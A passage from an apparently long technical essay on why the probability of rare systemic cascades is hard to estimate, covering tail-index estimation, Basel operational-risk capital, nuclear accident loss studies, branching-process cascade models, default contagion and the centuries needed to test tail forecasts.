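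These intervals are far narrower than those for ten crises, and may be somewhat too narrow. In simulations that met the method's assumptions, the nominal 95% intervals for this kind of day contained the true value about 90% of the time. Hoga also found that the intervals for JP Morgan Chase were widest in 2008 and March 2020, when regulators most needed precision. This was mainly because the bank's shares were volatile, and volatility scales up both the forecast and its interval.

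A one-in-1,000 trading day comes about every four years, and share prices can fall on such a day without any bank failing. Hoga's method measures fairly well how strongly banks' market losses coincide. To estimate from this the probability that a cascade of defaults brings down a large part of the system, a modeller would need a separate model of how losses turn into failures.

### Choosing a threshold

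The generalized Pareto distribution describes only the tail, so lowering the threshold to make k large, as the table might suggest, brings in ordinary losses that may follow another pattern. Németh and Zempléni note that the estimate has a large variance if k is too small and is likely to be biased if k is too large. The Hill estimate is certain to approach the true value only if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, which gives little guidance for choosing k in a sample of fixed size.

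Practitioners use rules of thumb to decide how many of the largest observations to treat as extreme. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, favour the largest 5% of losses, while Hoffmann and Börner report that studies in finance and insurance prefer 10–15%. Hoffmann and Börner add that estimates far out in the tail become numerically difficult with fewer than 50 extreme observations. A tenth of the 164 crises in Laeven and Valencia's database is about 16, and fewer if crises from the same episode are counted as one.

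Automatic rules can also go wrong, including one that chooses the threshold at which the fitted power law lies closest to the data. When Németh and Zempléni applied this rule to simulated samples with a true ξ of 1, the average estimate was 0.85 with 500 observations and 0.86 with 10,000, so the tail looked thinner than it was at both sample sizes. The error was regular enough that they could largely correct it with a linear formula, but they recommend their method only for samples of at least 500.

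A deeper problem is that the tail may take its final form only beyond the range of the data. Suppose 99% of losses come from a process with a tail index of 3 and 1% from a process with an index of 1, and both start at a loss of one unit:

P(X > x) = 0.99x^(−3) + 0.01x^(−1).

The true tail index is 1 because the second process dominates the largest losses, but it does so only above about 10 units, a level that two losses in 1,000 exceed. A modeller with 1,000 observations who uses the largest 50 will typically get a Hill estimate of about 2.6, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 3.3 that excludes the true value. Extrapolating from this estimate would make the probability of a loss above 1,000 units about a thousand times too low.

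The interval fails here because its formula accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the tail above the threshold already has its final shape. Mathematical conditions on how fast the tail settles into that shape would rule out such failures if met, but Jordanova and Petkova (2017), in *Measuring heavy-tailedness of distributions*, point out that practitioners find them difficult to check. They are difficult to check in the example because the sample contains only about two observations from the region that matters.

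### When the average loss is infinite

If the tail index is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. Every sample has a finite average, but this average tends to keep rising as data accumulate, because eventually a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. The interval from 0.57 to 2.43 contains 1, so ten extreme events with an estimated index of 1.5 are not enough to determine whether the expected loss is finite. An insurer trying to charge the expected loss plus a margin would not know whether any price was sufficient.

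*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) discusses how an infinite mean also reverses the usual advice to spread risks. Suppose 100 firms with independent losses agree to share them equally. For very large amounts x, the chance that each firm's share exceeds x is about 100^(1−α) times the chance that a single firm's own loss does, where α is the tail index. Sharing therefore makes an extreme loss ten times less likely for each firm if α is 1.5, but ten times more likely if α is 0.5, because every firm then bears part of the largest loss among the hundred. Ten events are too few to tell reliably whether α is in the range where sharing helps or the range where it harms.

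Regulators set capital for banks' trading losses using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. If the mean loss is infinite, so is expected shortfall. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that even if the mean is finite, N observations from a power law do not generally allow a reliable estimate of expected shortfall for probabilities below c/N, where c is a constant. Estimating it at a probability ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many observations.

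Even a finite mean can take a great deal of data to estimate. Nassim Nicholas Taleb proposed a measure of this, κ (kappa), in *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018). Let M(n) be the average absolute distance between the sum of n independent observations and its expected value. For a Gaussian, or normal, variable, M(n) grows in proportion to n^(1/2). Taleb writes the growth for other variables as n^(1/(2−κ)), so a Gaussian has a κ of 0. The closer κ is to 1, the less more data improves an average as an estimate of the mean. Over the first 30 observations, a Pareto variable (a pure power law above some minimum) has a κ of 0.32 if its tail index is 3, and 0.79 if its index is 1.25.

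Taleb converts κ into sample sizes. A Pareto variable with an index of 3 would need 543 observations for its average to be as accurate as that of 30 observations of a Gaussian with the same average deviation. With an index of 1.14, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, it would need more than a billion extra observations. Taleb's conversion formula overstates both numbers. Accuracy here is measured by the average absolute error of the mean, which can never exceed the standard deviation of the mean, so 114 observations are enough in the first case. A direct calculation gives about 60 for the first case and about 1.6 million for the second. Taleb's argument still holds, because no record of crises contains a million independent events.

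### A physical limit on losses

Real losses have an upper limit, H. A bank cannot lose more than it is worth, and Taleb and Cirillo (2015) note in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that a war cannot kill more people than there are. The mean loss must therefore be finite, even if the data look exactly like a power law with an index below 1. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a bank worth $10 billion. An infinite-mean model would allow it to lose $15 billion, but for the bank that is the same as losing $10 billion, since either loss would ruin it.

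Their method transforms each loss Y, which lies between a minimum L and the limit H, into

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

Z is almost the same as Y for losses far below H, and grows without bound as Y approaches H. The modeller fits a generalized Pareto distribution to Z, then reverses the transformation to find the mean of Y. Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

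Suppose the $10 billion bank uses a threshold of $10 million and finds a pure power law with a tail index of 0.8. If every loss above $10 billion counts as $10 billion, the average loss above the threshold is $159 million. Cirillo and Taleb's smoother version gives $143 million. For a bank worth $100 billion with the same threshold and index, the simple cap gives $275 million. The limit therefore strongly affects the average, although neither bank may ever have had a loss near it.

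The limit makes the mean finite, but estimates of it are still imprecise. For the $10 billion bank, the interval from 0.57 to 2.43 gives an average loss between $17 million and $440 million. The average of past losses is also unsafe to use, even with a limit. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the method to deaths in wars and found that the shadow mean was up to almost three times the sample mean in one version of the data and up to 7.5 times in another. The sample mean is lower because the sample contains no war close to the limit.

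Cirillo and Taleb's calculation covers only the bank's own loss, not further losses that may spread through the system. For a cascade, the appropriate limit is the value of everything it could reach. That may be many times the value of the unit that failed first, and it is harder to determine than the size of one bank's balance sheet.

### Capital for a loss expected once in a thousand years

Bank regulators ran a large practical trial of these methods. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events, and it includes fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the advanced measurement approach, which let banks calculate their capital for operational risk with their own models. As Rachev, Chernobai and Menn describe the calculation, a bank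 estimates the loss it has a small chance, such as 0.1%, of exceeding in one year for each of eight business lines and seven types of event, and adds up the results.

Each of these is a loss expected once in a thousand years, but the rules required only five years of the bank's own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. For a power-law tail, the loss expected once in 1,000 years is 200^(1/α) times the loss expected once in five years. That is 34 times if the tail index α is 1.5, 200 times if it is 1, and about 1,900 times if it is 0.7. Banks could add data from other banks and scenarios from their own experts, but the other banks differed from them and the scenarios depended on judgement. Dividing the losses into 56 combinations of business line and event type also left little data for each. A bank with 1,000 large losses would have had about 18 per combination on average.

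Cirillo and Taleb report that Marco Moscadelli, who analysed banks' loss data in 2004, found tails so heavy that the mean was infinite in corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. One such business line is enough to make the whole bank's expected loss infinite. In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin described how one loss can ruin a bank by exceeding all the capital it holds against such events.

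Thinner tails also cause problems. Hoffmann and Börner found that the estimated 99.9% point of a generalized Pareto distribution is too high on average, and more so for smaller samples and fatter tails. In one example with 100 observations and a tail index of 4, the average overestimate was 13%. Their formula reduces this bias but cannot remove the scatter from one sample to the next. Suppose that two banks face identical risks with a tail index of 1.5, and that each has 100 extreme losses. Even if both knew their five-year loss exactly, their estimates of the thousand-year loss would differ by more than a factor of two in about one case in six.

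In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), and it adopted a replacement in December 2017. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) said that the AMA was inherently complex and that banks' results lacked comparability because their modelling practices varied widely. These problems had made capital requirements more variable and eroded confidence in capital ratios. Jimi Hinchliffe argued in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?* that banks' failings and significant regulatory failures had both undermined the approach.

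When a few years of data cannot determine the tail, estimates of a thousand-year loss depend heavily on the choice of threshold, distribution and outside data, so banks that make different reasonable choices will get different capital requirements. This probably explains part of the lack of comparability, though the Committee did not say that such a loss is impossible to estimate from so little data. Supervisors also could not wait to see whose model was right, because a few decades of losses would usually not distinguish a correct forecast from one that is too low by half.

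The replacement is a simpler, single formula that combines figures from a bank's accounts with its past losses. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, tested the proposed version on hypothetical and realistic cases and found that it did not respond appropriately when a bank's risks changed. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) also criticizes the formula as insensitive to risk, and as unstable. Banks planned to keep using their own models for the additional capital that supervisors set bank by bank, according to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* in the trade journal Risk.net. There, a model's result informs a discussion instead of fixing a legal minimum, which is a better use for an estimate with such a wide margin of error.

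### Events with a mechanism of their own

All these methods assume that the largest events belong to the same population as other large events. The physicist Didier Sornette disputes this in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), arguing that in many complex systems the most extreme events are even "wilder" than a power law fitted to the rest would predict. In the term "dragon-king", "king" refers to monarchs whose fortunes lie far above the power law that describes their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" refers to an animal of a different kind.

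The proposed explanation is that an additional mechanism sometimes amplifies an event that would otherwise have stopped. If Sornette is right, a modeller who extrapolates from moderately large losses will underestimate the chance of the largest, however many moderate losses there are. But the additional mechanism might also produce warning signs. *Prediction* (2010) contrasts this hypothesis with the view that a great earthquake is just a small earthquake that did not stop, in which case nothing about its beginning could reveal how large it would become.

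The evidence for dragon-kings, extreme events that lie outside the distribution of the others, is mixed. *Dragon-kings* (2012) cites work in which the largest financial drawdowns (falls in price from a peak to the next low) are such outliers, and *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) says that studies in many fields have reported them. But *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) considers the evidence inconclusive in several cases and notes that dragon-kings are difficult to tell from ordinary large events. This difficulty is unavoidable with only one or two candidates, because the largest value in a heavy-tailed sample often stands well apart from the rest by chance.

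For cascades, there is a theoretical reason to take the idea seriously. Contagion among the well-connected banks in Gai and Kapadia's simulations was very rare but total. A modeller who fitted a tail to the runs without contagion, where the damage stayed small, would have no reason to expect a total collapse. The model has the mechanism that Sornette's argument requires, because repeated defaults bring down banks that could survive a single one.

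Defenders of extreme-value statistics can reply that the method at least shows how uncertain its estimates are, and this reply has some force when there are very few events. Suppose ten extreme losses give an estimated tail index of 1.5, and one that was three times the threshold is replaced with a dragon-king 1,000 times the threshold. The estimate falls to 0.8, and the estimated chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds 100 times the threshold rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Both new values lie within the intervals implied by the original ten losses, so someone who had taken the whole interval seriously, rather than using only the central estimate, would have been warned.

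The reply is weaker when there are more data. As the number of moderate losses grows, the interval shrinks around the index of the process that produces them, even if another process governs the largest events. In the earlier two-process example, 50 extreme losses were enough to give an interval that excluded the true value. Reporting how the estimate changes with the threshold is a partial safeguard, but it helps only if the sample contains some events from the second process. If it contains none, the modeller has to learn about the amplifying mechanism from the structure of the system, such as how many defaults each bank could survive.

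## Whether small cascades reveal the chance of large ones

Extreme-value statistics uses only the largest events on record, but a cascade model can also use the small ones, which are far more common. If small and large cascades come from the same process, a modeller can estimate its parameters from small cascades and then calculate how often a very large one should occur. This is the most promising way to deal with the shortage of crises, because in principle it works for a system that has never had one.

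Using small cascades to estimate the chance of large ones could save a great deal of data. In a Poisson branching process with R = 0.9, about one cascade in 100,000 reaches 1,000 failures. To estimate this chance within a factor of two with 95% confidence, a modeller needs a record of roughly 800,000 cascades when counting only those that large, but about 12,000 when the process is known to be Poisson branching and R is estimated from cascades of every size.

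Calculating the chance of large cascades from small ones depends on four premises. Small cascades must provide precise enough estimates of the model's parameters, one mechanism must produce cascades of all sizes, the data must distinguish that mechanism from alternatives, and the parameters must stay the same in a crisis.

### How precisely small cascades fix R

In a Poisson branching process that starts with one failure, the probability that exactly n units fail in total is

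P(n) = e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

Suppose a modeller has records of k cascades with S failures between them. Multiplying the k probabilities gives a likelihood proportional to e^(−RS) R^(S−k), which is highest at

R̂ = 1 − k/S.

The estimate of R is one minus the inverse of the average cascade size. With k cascades, its standard error is √(R(1 − R)/k). For 100 cascades and a true R of 0.9, this is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, so the 95% interval is about ±0.06.

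That would not be precise enough to estimate the chance of a large cascade. For large n, P(n) is close to n^(−3/2) e^(−cn) / (R√(2π)), where c = R − 1 − ln R. When R is near 1, c is about (1 − R)²/2, so halving the distance between R and 1 divides c by about four. For example, c is 0.0054 at R = 0.90 and 0.0013 at R = 0.95. Adding up P(n) from n = 1,000 gives the chances in the table.

| R | Average cascade size | Chance of 1,000 failures or more |
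|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 6 | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 in 660 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 1 in 320 |

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 only doubles the average size, but it makes a cascade of 1,000 about 150 times more likely. The interval from 100 cascades runs from 0.84 to 0.96, which covers everything in the table. With 3,500 cascades the interval narrows to ±0.01, but the chance of a cascade of 1,000 still ranges from 1 in 380,000 to 1 in 30,000.

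An operator with a large automated log may well have the 12,000 cascades needed for an adequate sample, but the log also has to be complete. At R = 0.9, 41% of cascades end with the first failure, and staff might not log these because nothing spread. The average size of the remaining cascades is 16, not 10, so the formula gives an R of 0.938 and a chance of about 1 in 1,700 for a cascade of 1,000. This is nearly 60 times too high, and more data from the same log would not correct it.

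The chance of a large cascade also depends on how much the number of further failures each failure causes varies around its average, R. If R is still 0.9 but the number follows a geometric distribution, which is more variable than a Poisson one, the chance of a cascade of 1,000 is about 1 in 6,800, or 15 times higher than in the Poisson case. To allow for this, the modeller needs to know how many further failures each failure caused, and a list of cascade sizes provides only indirect evidence of that.

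### The nuclear accident study

The nuclear industry offers a real example of this sensitivity. Its engineers estimate risk with probabilistic safety assessment, which uses a tree of possible failures to trace how an initial fault could lead to an accident and assigns a probability to each branch. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the results with actual losses. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were too few for a statistical test, so the paper also included small and medium-sized events. It used a database of 99 events that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage, which Benjamin Sovacool had compiled from archives and news reports.

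The losses followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The curve from safety assessments fell much faster and was too low by a factor of about 100 for events costing more than $1 billion.

To explain the gap, Sornette and colleagues used a simple cascade model. An accident begins with some initial damage and continues to another step with probability β. The damage added at each step is Λ times the damage added at the step before. The chance of getting through at least n steps is then βⁿ, while the total damage after many steps grows roughly in proportion to Λⁿ. For damage to reach a large multiple x of its starting scale, n must be about ln x/ln Λ. The probability of this is β^(ln x/ln Λ), which is the same as x^(−α) with

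α = |ln β| / ln Λ.

They fitted the model to both curves.

| | Continuation probability β | Damage factor Λ | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessments | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Recorded losses | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.5 |

The parameters differ by only about 5%, but a loss ten times as large is 144 times rarer with the values from safety assessments and 3.5 times rarer with those from recorded losses. Changing either parameter alone would lower the tail index from 2.2 to about 1.1. Sornette and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to β being close to 1, which they think probably results from optimising the design and operation of complex systems.

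The study's fit shows that a small error in parameters such as β and Λ can turn a moderate tail into one with an infinite mean. It does not show that engineers' estimates of the chance of an accident getting worse were off by five percentage points, because no engineer estimated β or Λ, which summarize two whole curves. The two parameters are also hard to separate, since the tail index depends only on the ratio of their logarithms. A β of 0.90 with a Λ of 1.22, for example, would give the same tail as the values fitted to recorded losses.

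Sornette and colleagues warned that the database was a best effort and not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. Later work confirmed the heavy tail but changed other results. Hofert and Wüthrich (2012), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, also concluded that the losses required a model with an infinite mean. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, enlarged the database to 174 events and found a tail index of about 0.55 for the period since 1980. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage.

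The 2012 study had found no significant change over time in the distribution of losses, but a larger set of events showed a change around 1980. Among events that cost more than $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became heavier. Someone who monitored only typical accidents would have seen their losses fall and might have concluded that catastrophes were becoming less likely too.

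The forecasts have also changed. The 2015 paper put the chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years at 50%, but warned that such estimates are tremendously uncertain. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, enlarged the database again, to 216 events, and estimated one such accident every 60 to 150 years.

According to the 2015 paper, specialists in safety assessment object that the comparison with recorded losses is unfair because most assessments have a limited scope, often covering only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. The database includes accidents of every origin, at other nuclear facilities as well as power plants. This difference in scope explains part of the gap even if the engineers' probabilities are correct, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know the total risk.

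*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with the 2012 paper, helped narrow the gap by using near misses. It assigns each near miss the probability that it would have led to core damage. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a yearly rate. For example, ten near misses with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, give a rate of one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. For American reactors, the estimated rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, to below one in 10,000 reactor-years, similar to the figures in current safety assessments.

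This is probably the best way to use small events in a well-understood system, because engineers can examine what stopped each one. However, it is not an independent check on the assessments, because the near-miss probabilities come from the same kind of model. In the United States, regulators' models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010. The method also provides little information about how much damage follows a reactor core melting, since it estimates only how often that happens.

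### One mechanism at every size

Even a perfect estimate of R predicts only the cascades caused by contagion. Suppose a system of many thousands of units has mild contagion, with an R of 0.5. One trigger in 10,000 is a common shock, such as a faulty update, that disables 1,000 units at once. The other 9,999 start ordinary cascades.

A record of 1,000 cascades has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no common shock. Such a record looks exactly like one from a system without common shocks. The average cascade has two failures and the largest typically has about 20. The modeller correctly estimates an R close to 0.5, finds that the model fits well, and calculates that a cascade of 1,000 failures has a chance of less than 1 in 10^87. The true chance is 1 in 10,000. A record would need about 30,000 cascades to have a 95% chance of including even one shock.

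In the other 10% of cases, the record usually contains one event with 1,000 failures. This should alert the modeller that the model itself has to change. Refitting the same model with this event included raises the estimate of R to 0.67, but at that value a cascade of 1,000 failures still has a chance of less than 1 in 10^34.

Unlike the shock in this example, real common causes come in many sizes. A supplier whose failure could disable 1,000 units will probably have had shorter outages that disabled 20. An operator could distinguish those outages from contagion because the units would fail almost simultaneously, whereas contagion takes time. The operator can also list the suppliers and software that units share. There is therefore good reason to expect some warning of a large shock, but estimating its frequency from the smaller outages still requires extrapolating from 20 units to 1,000.

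One model of jumps in stock prices worked for small events but failed for large ones. Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues (2015), in *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets*, studied sudden price moves in 140 heavily traded American stocks, minute by minute. Their earlier model attributed these jumps to one common factor and a separate factor for each stock. It described well how often two stocks jumped in the same minute. But it implied that the number of stocks jumping together had a thin, Gaussian tail, while the data showed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. The model therefore underestimated the chance of events that involved half the market.

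Their new model lets each joint jump raise the chance of further ones for a few minutes. They calibrated it partly on how often a joint jump was followed by another of at least 10 stocks, and tested it on joint jumps of at least 30 and at least 60 stocks. They report that it captures this mutual triggering with considerable realism. Calibrating on smaller events and testing on larger ones is the right approach, but the model takes the frequency of each event size from the data, so it does not predict how common large events are from the frequency of small ones.

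The evidence from nuclear power also points to more than one mechanism. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, found that factors from outside the plant, such as the earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima, account for 95% of the risk. A large set of pump and valve failures would contain little information about how often such triggers occur. The 2015 study found that the four largest radiation releases lay well above the power law that fitted the smaller ones, as the dragon-king hypothesis predicts. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the analysis included only 15 releases, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

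Researchers now have better data to examine this. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* contains 1,250 events, which specialists classified by origin, chain of failures and contributing factors. Modellers can use such records to fit separate curves to internal faults and external shocks.

### Contagion or a hidden common cause

Fitting mechanisms separately requires telling them apart. In the new stock market model, 85% of the joint jumps come from earlier jumps and 15% from outside causes. Calcagnile and colleagues support this by showing that only about 40% of the large joint jumps followed a scheduled economic announcement within 15 minutes. But unscheduled news also affects many stocks, and if it arrives in bursts, the model will count some of its effects as contagion.

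Economists have long argued over the same problem with corporate defaults, which cluster in time. Companies may default together because they face the same recession, because one default harms other companies, or because they share a weakness that nobody has measured. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested whether observable conditions alone could explain the clustering. They used data on 2,770 American companies, of which 495 defaulted between 1979 and 2004. Their model estimated each company's default risk from its debts, its share price, interest rates and the stock market.

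They then divided the 25 years into periods of unequal length in which the model expected the same number of defaults, for instance eight. If the observable conditions explained all the clustering, the actual numbers would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of eight. The actual numbers varied too much to fit a Poisson distribution, whether the expected number was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Das and colleagues concluded that the model was missing something, but their test could not show whether it was contagion, a hidden common factor, or an observable condition they had left out.

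A hidden factor can look much like contagion. When Enron collapsed, investors learned that its accounts had been misleading and that other companies might have used the same practices. Estimates of the other companies' default risk would then rise just after Enron's default, even if it had not harmed them. The same ambiguity arises when AI agents that share a model fail one after another.

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, added a hidden factor that affects all companies and changes over time. They tested its importance on 1,813 companies active in January 1998, 195 of which defaulted in the next five years. Without the factor, the model gave only a 1% chance of more than 150 defaults. With it, the 99th percentile rose from 150 to 265 defaults, and the actual 195 became a bad but not extraordinary outcome, at about the 91st percentile.

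The hidden factor made a large difference to the tail, but the study could not show that contagion was unimportant, because its framework did not include contagion. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, allowed for observable factors, hidden factors and contagion. They found strong evidence for contagion, and no significant clustering remained once they had accounted for all three. Their test is more convincing on this question because it tested the explanations against each other. Its result still depends on how they modelled the hidden factor, because a factor that can change abruptly would explain some of the clustering that would be attributed to contagion if the factor changed more slowly.

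The problem is harder still without the dates of individual defaults. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, used only 104 annual default counts, from 1920 to 2023. In a comparison of separate models, one with a common factor and no contagion fitted better than either of two contagion models. Mori then let economic conditions vary from year to year and tested whether adding contagion improved the fit.

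The answer depends on the kind of contagion. If every default adds to the danger for other companies, adding one parameter for contagion makes the data about 40 million times more probable. If a single infectious default exposes all companies and further ones add nothing, the best estimate for the full set of companies is no contagion. Such contagion could still exist, because its effects on yearly totals may be too similar to those of a changing economy to tell apart. Mori also cautions that a more flexible model of the economy could change the results.

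The choice of mechanism affects the tail as well. For a pool of average size, about 2,600 companies, the model without contagion puts the 99th percentile at 170 defaults a year. Adding cumulative contagion lowers it to 136, close to the 141 in the record. The tail gets thinner because contagion explains part of the clustering, so the model needs smaller swings in the economy to explain the rest. The mechanism also determines which remedies would work, since cutting the links between companies limits contagion but does nothing about a shared weakness.

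A model's conclusions may depend strongly on parameters that are hard to estimate from the data. In *Measuring "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models*, Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan (2024) compare this dependence to astronomers' reliance on matter that they cannot observe directly. One example is the rare-disaster explanation for high share returns, which Barro also studied. Consumption data barely constrain the probability of a disaster, so economists can choose the value that makes the theory match share prices, but the match is then poor evidence for the theory. The paper measures how much of the apparent knowledge about the parameters comes from imposing the theory rather than from the underlying data. A model that depends heavily on knowledge gained by imposing the theory is hard to refute and likely to perform poorly on new data.

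The frequency of the common shock in the earlier example is dark matter in this sense. A record of 1,000 cascades without a shock has a probability of 100% if shocks never happen and 90% if they occur once in 10,000 triggers. Such a record is only weak evidence for the first frequency over the second, but the chance of a very large cascade depends almost entirely on which is correct.

A parameter that the data barely constrain is harmless if the forecast doesn't depend much on it. Duffie and colleagues could not precisely estimate how quickly their hidden factor returns to its average level. When they allowed for uncertainty about this and about the factor's volatility, the 99th percentile of defaults rose only from 265 to 275. Modellers can do the same with any cascade model by varying each parameter over the range that the data allow and recalculating the tail. This shows which parameters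 need better data, though it will not reveal a mechanism that the model leaves out.

### Behaviour under stress

Even the right mechanism and an exact estimate of R would not be enough if R changed during a crisis. In *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem*, the economist Jon Danielsson argues that on about 999 days in 1,000, banks try to make a profit by borrowing and lending. On the remaining day they try to survive, even at a large loss. They stop lending, hoard cash and sell what they can, and this causes most of the damage. He notes that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis once in 43 years, so one day in 1,000 amounts to about 11 trading days per crisis.

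Data from days without a crisis show how profit-seeking banks respond to small losses. Danielsson concludes that models based on those days cannot forecast how likely a crisis is or how it would develop. In his view, two common measures of market risk have the same weakness, because they concern losses that occur as often as one day in 100 or one day in 40. He adds that regulation can increase the danger, because if every bank follows the same rules for measuring and reducing risk, they will all try to sell at once.

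A branching process shows how much such a change could matter. Suppose R is 0.9 until 300 units have failed, then rises to 1.2 because the remaining units start to protect themselves in ways that harm their neighbours. About one cascade in 530 reaches 300 failures. In a very large system, the 300th failure alone then has a 31% chance of starting an outbreak that keeps growing, so the chance of a cascade of 1,000 failures is at least 1 in 1,700, about 60 times higher than if R had stayed at 0.9. Yet 83% of records with 100 cascades would include none that reached 300 failures, and those records would contain no evidence of the change.

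Stress can also slow a cascade by prompting people to intervene. Central banks lend to banks in trouble, and operators disconnect faulty equipment or stop a program that is behaving strangely. If such responses dominate, extrapolating from small cascades will overstate the chance of a large one. A modeller who has seen only small cascades has no estimate of how much R changes under stress, and may not know whether it rises or falls.

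Danielsson's argument applies most strongly to systems whose units make decisions. Protective devices disconnect an overloaded power line at settings that engineers chose in advance and that stay the same in a crisis, so engineers can calculate or test the response beforehand. Banks cannot be tested this way. Danielsson expects AI to make the problem worse, because software that manages a bank's cash could withdraw it within minutes.

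His claim that ordinary days reveal nothing about the likelihood of a crisis is too strong. He names excessive debt and dependence on easily available cash as the underlying causes of crises, and supervisors can measure both on any day. Sufi and Taylor's finding that crises tend to follow credit booms also shows that calm periods contain some information about when a crisis is more likely, though much less about how far it would spread.

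Smaller emergencies can provide some of the evidence that is missing because systemic crises are rare. They put a few institutions under real pressure without endangering the whole system. When the investment firm Archegos could not meet its lenders' demands for cash, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs pulled out almost at once and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse hesitated and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively. A modeller estimating how fast banks pull out under stress would have found two very different answers among these four banks.

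## Testing tail forecasts against events not used to fit them

A model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any set of past crises. An out-of-sample test is harder to pass, because it compares the model's forecasts with events not used to fit the model. Weather forecasters run such tests every day, and banks run them on their trading losses, but for systemic crises they would take centuries. There is also no fixed amount of data that guarantees the usual methods of scoring forecasts will favour the right tail index.

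### How long a test would take

Suppose a model puts the probability of a crisis above some size at 1% per year. The chance of seeing no such crisis in n years is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 299 years. A supervisor who sees none in a century has learned little, since the chance of that is 37% if the forecast is right and 13% if the true probability is 2%.

Telling a yearly probability of 1% from one of 2% takes even longer. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast and want an 80% chance of rejecting a wrong one. The number of years needed is then about

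n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the forecast and p₁ the true probability. With 1% and 2% this gives (0.2815/0.01)², or about 790 years. An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that crises come in whole numbers, gives about 850. Over 800 years we would expect 8 crises in one case and 16 in the other, and chance often makes such counts overlap. With a record of 131 years, like the one in which Reinhart and Rogoff found five worldwide crises, the test would detect the doubling only about 27% of the time.

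Large errors can be detected sooner. If the true probability is 10% instead of 1%, 29 years are enough. Forecasts of frequent events are also much easier to test. A bank testing whether its losses exceed a limit on 1% or 2% of trading days needs the same 800 or so observations, but collects them in a little over three years.

Pooling countries shortens the wait for a test of national crisis rates, but not for a test of the rate of worldwide crises. Seventeen independent countries would supply 800 country-years in 47 years. But if the correlation between any two countries' crises in a given year is 0.1, the 17 count as about 6.5 independent countries, and the test takes about 120 years. If the correlation is 0.5, it takes more than 400 years.

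### Why scores can miss the wrong tail

Forecasters usually compare forecasts with a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty based on the outcome. The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that proper scoring rules cannot reliably distinguish forecasts with different tail behavior.

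Their first result is that when forecasters report only the tail index, no scoring method can always give the correct index a lower expected penalty than any other. Suppose one could, and take again a mixture of losses from one process with an index of 1 and another with an index of 3. The mixture's index is 1, however small the share of the first process. The answer "3" must have a lower expected penalty than "1" if all losses come from the second process, and a higher one if all come from the first. The difference between the two expected penalties changes linearly with the share of the first process, so at some share in between they are equal. The correct answer there is still 1, but "3" scores just as well, which contradicts the assumption.

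Asking for the whole distribution helps less than one might hope. Let G be the true distribution, with an index of 3, and F a distribution with an index of 1. A forecaster reports the mixture H = (1 − λ)G + λF, which has the wrong index for any λ above zero. Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecast A when outcomes come from B. Because the rule is proper, S(H, H) cannot exceed S(G, H). Outcomes from H come from G with probability 1 − λ and from F with probability λ, so we can split both sides into those two parts. Since S(H, F) is also at least S(F, F), rearranging gives

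S(H, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

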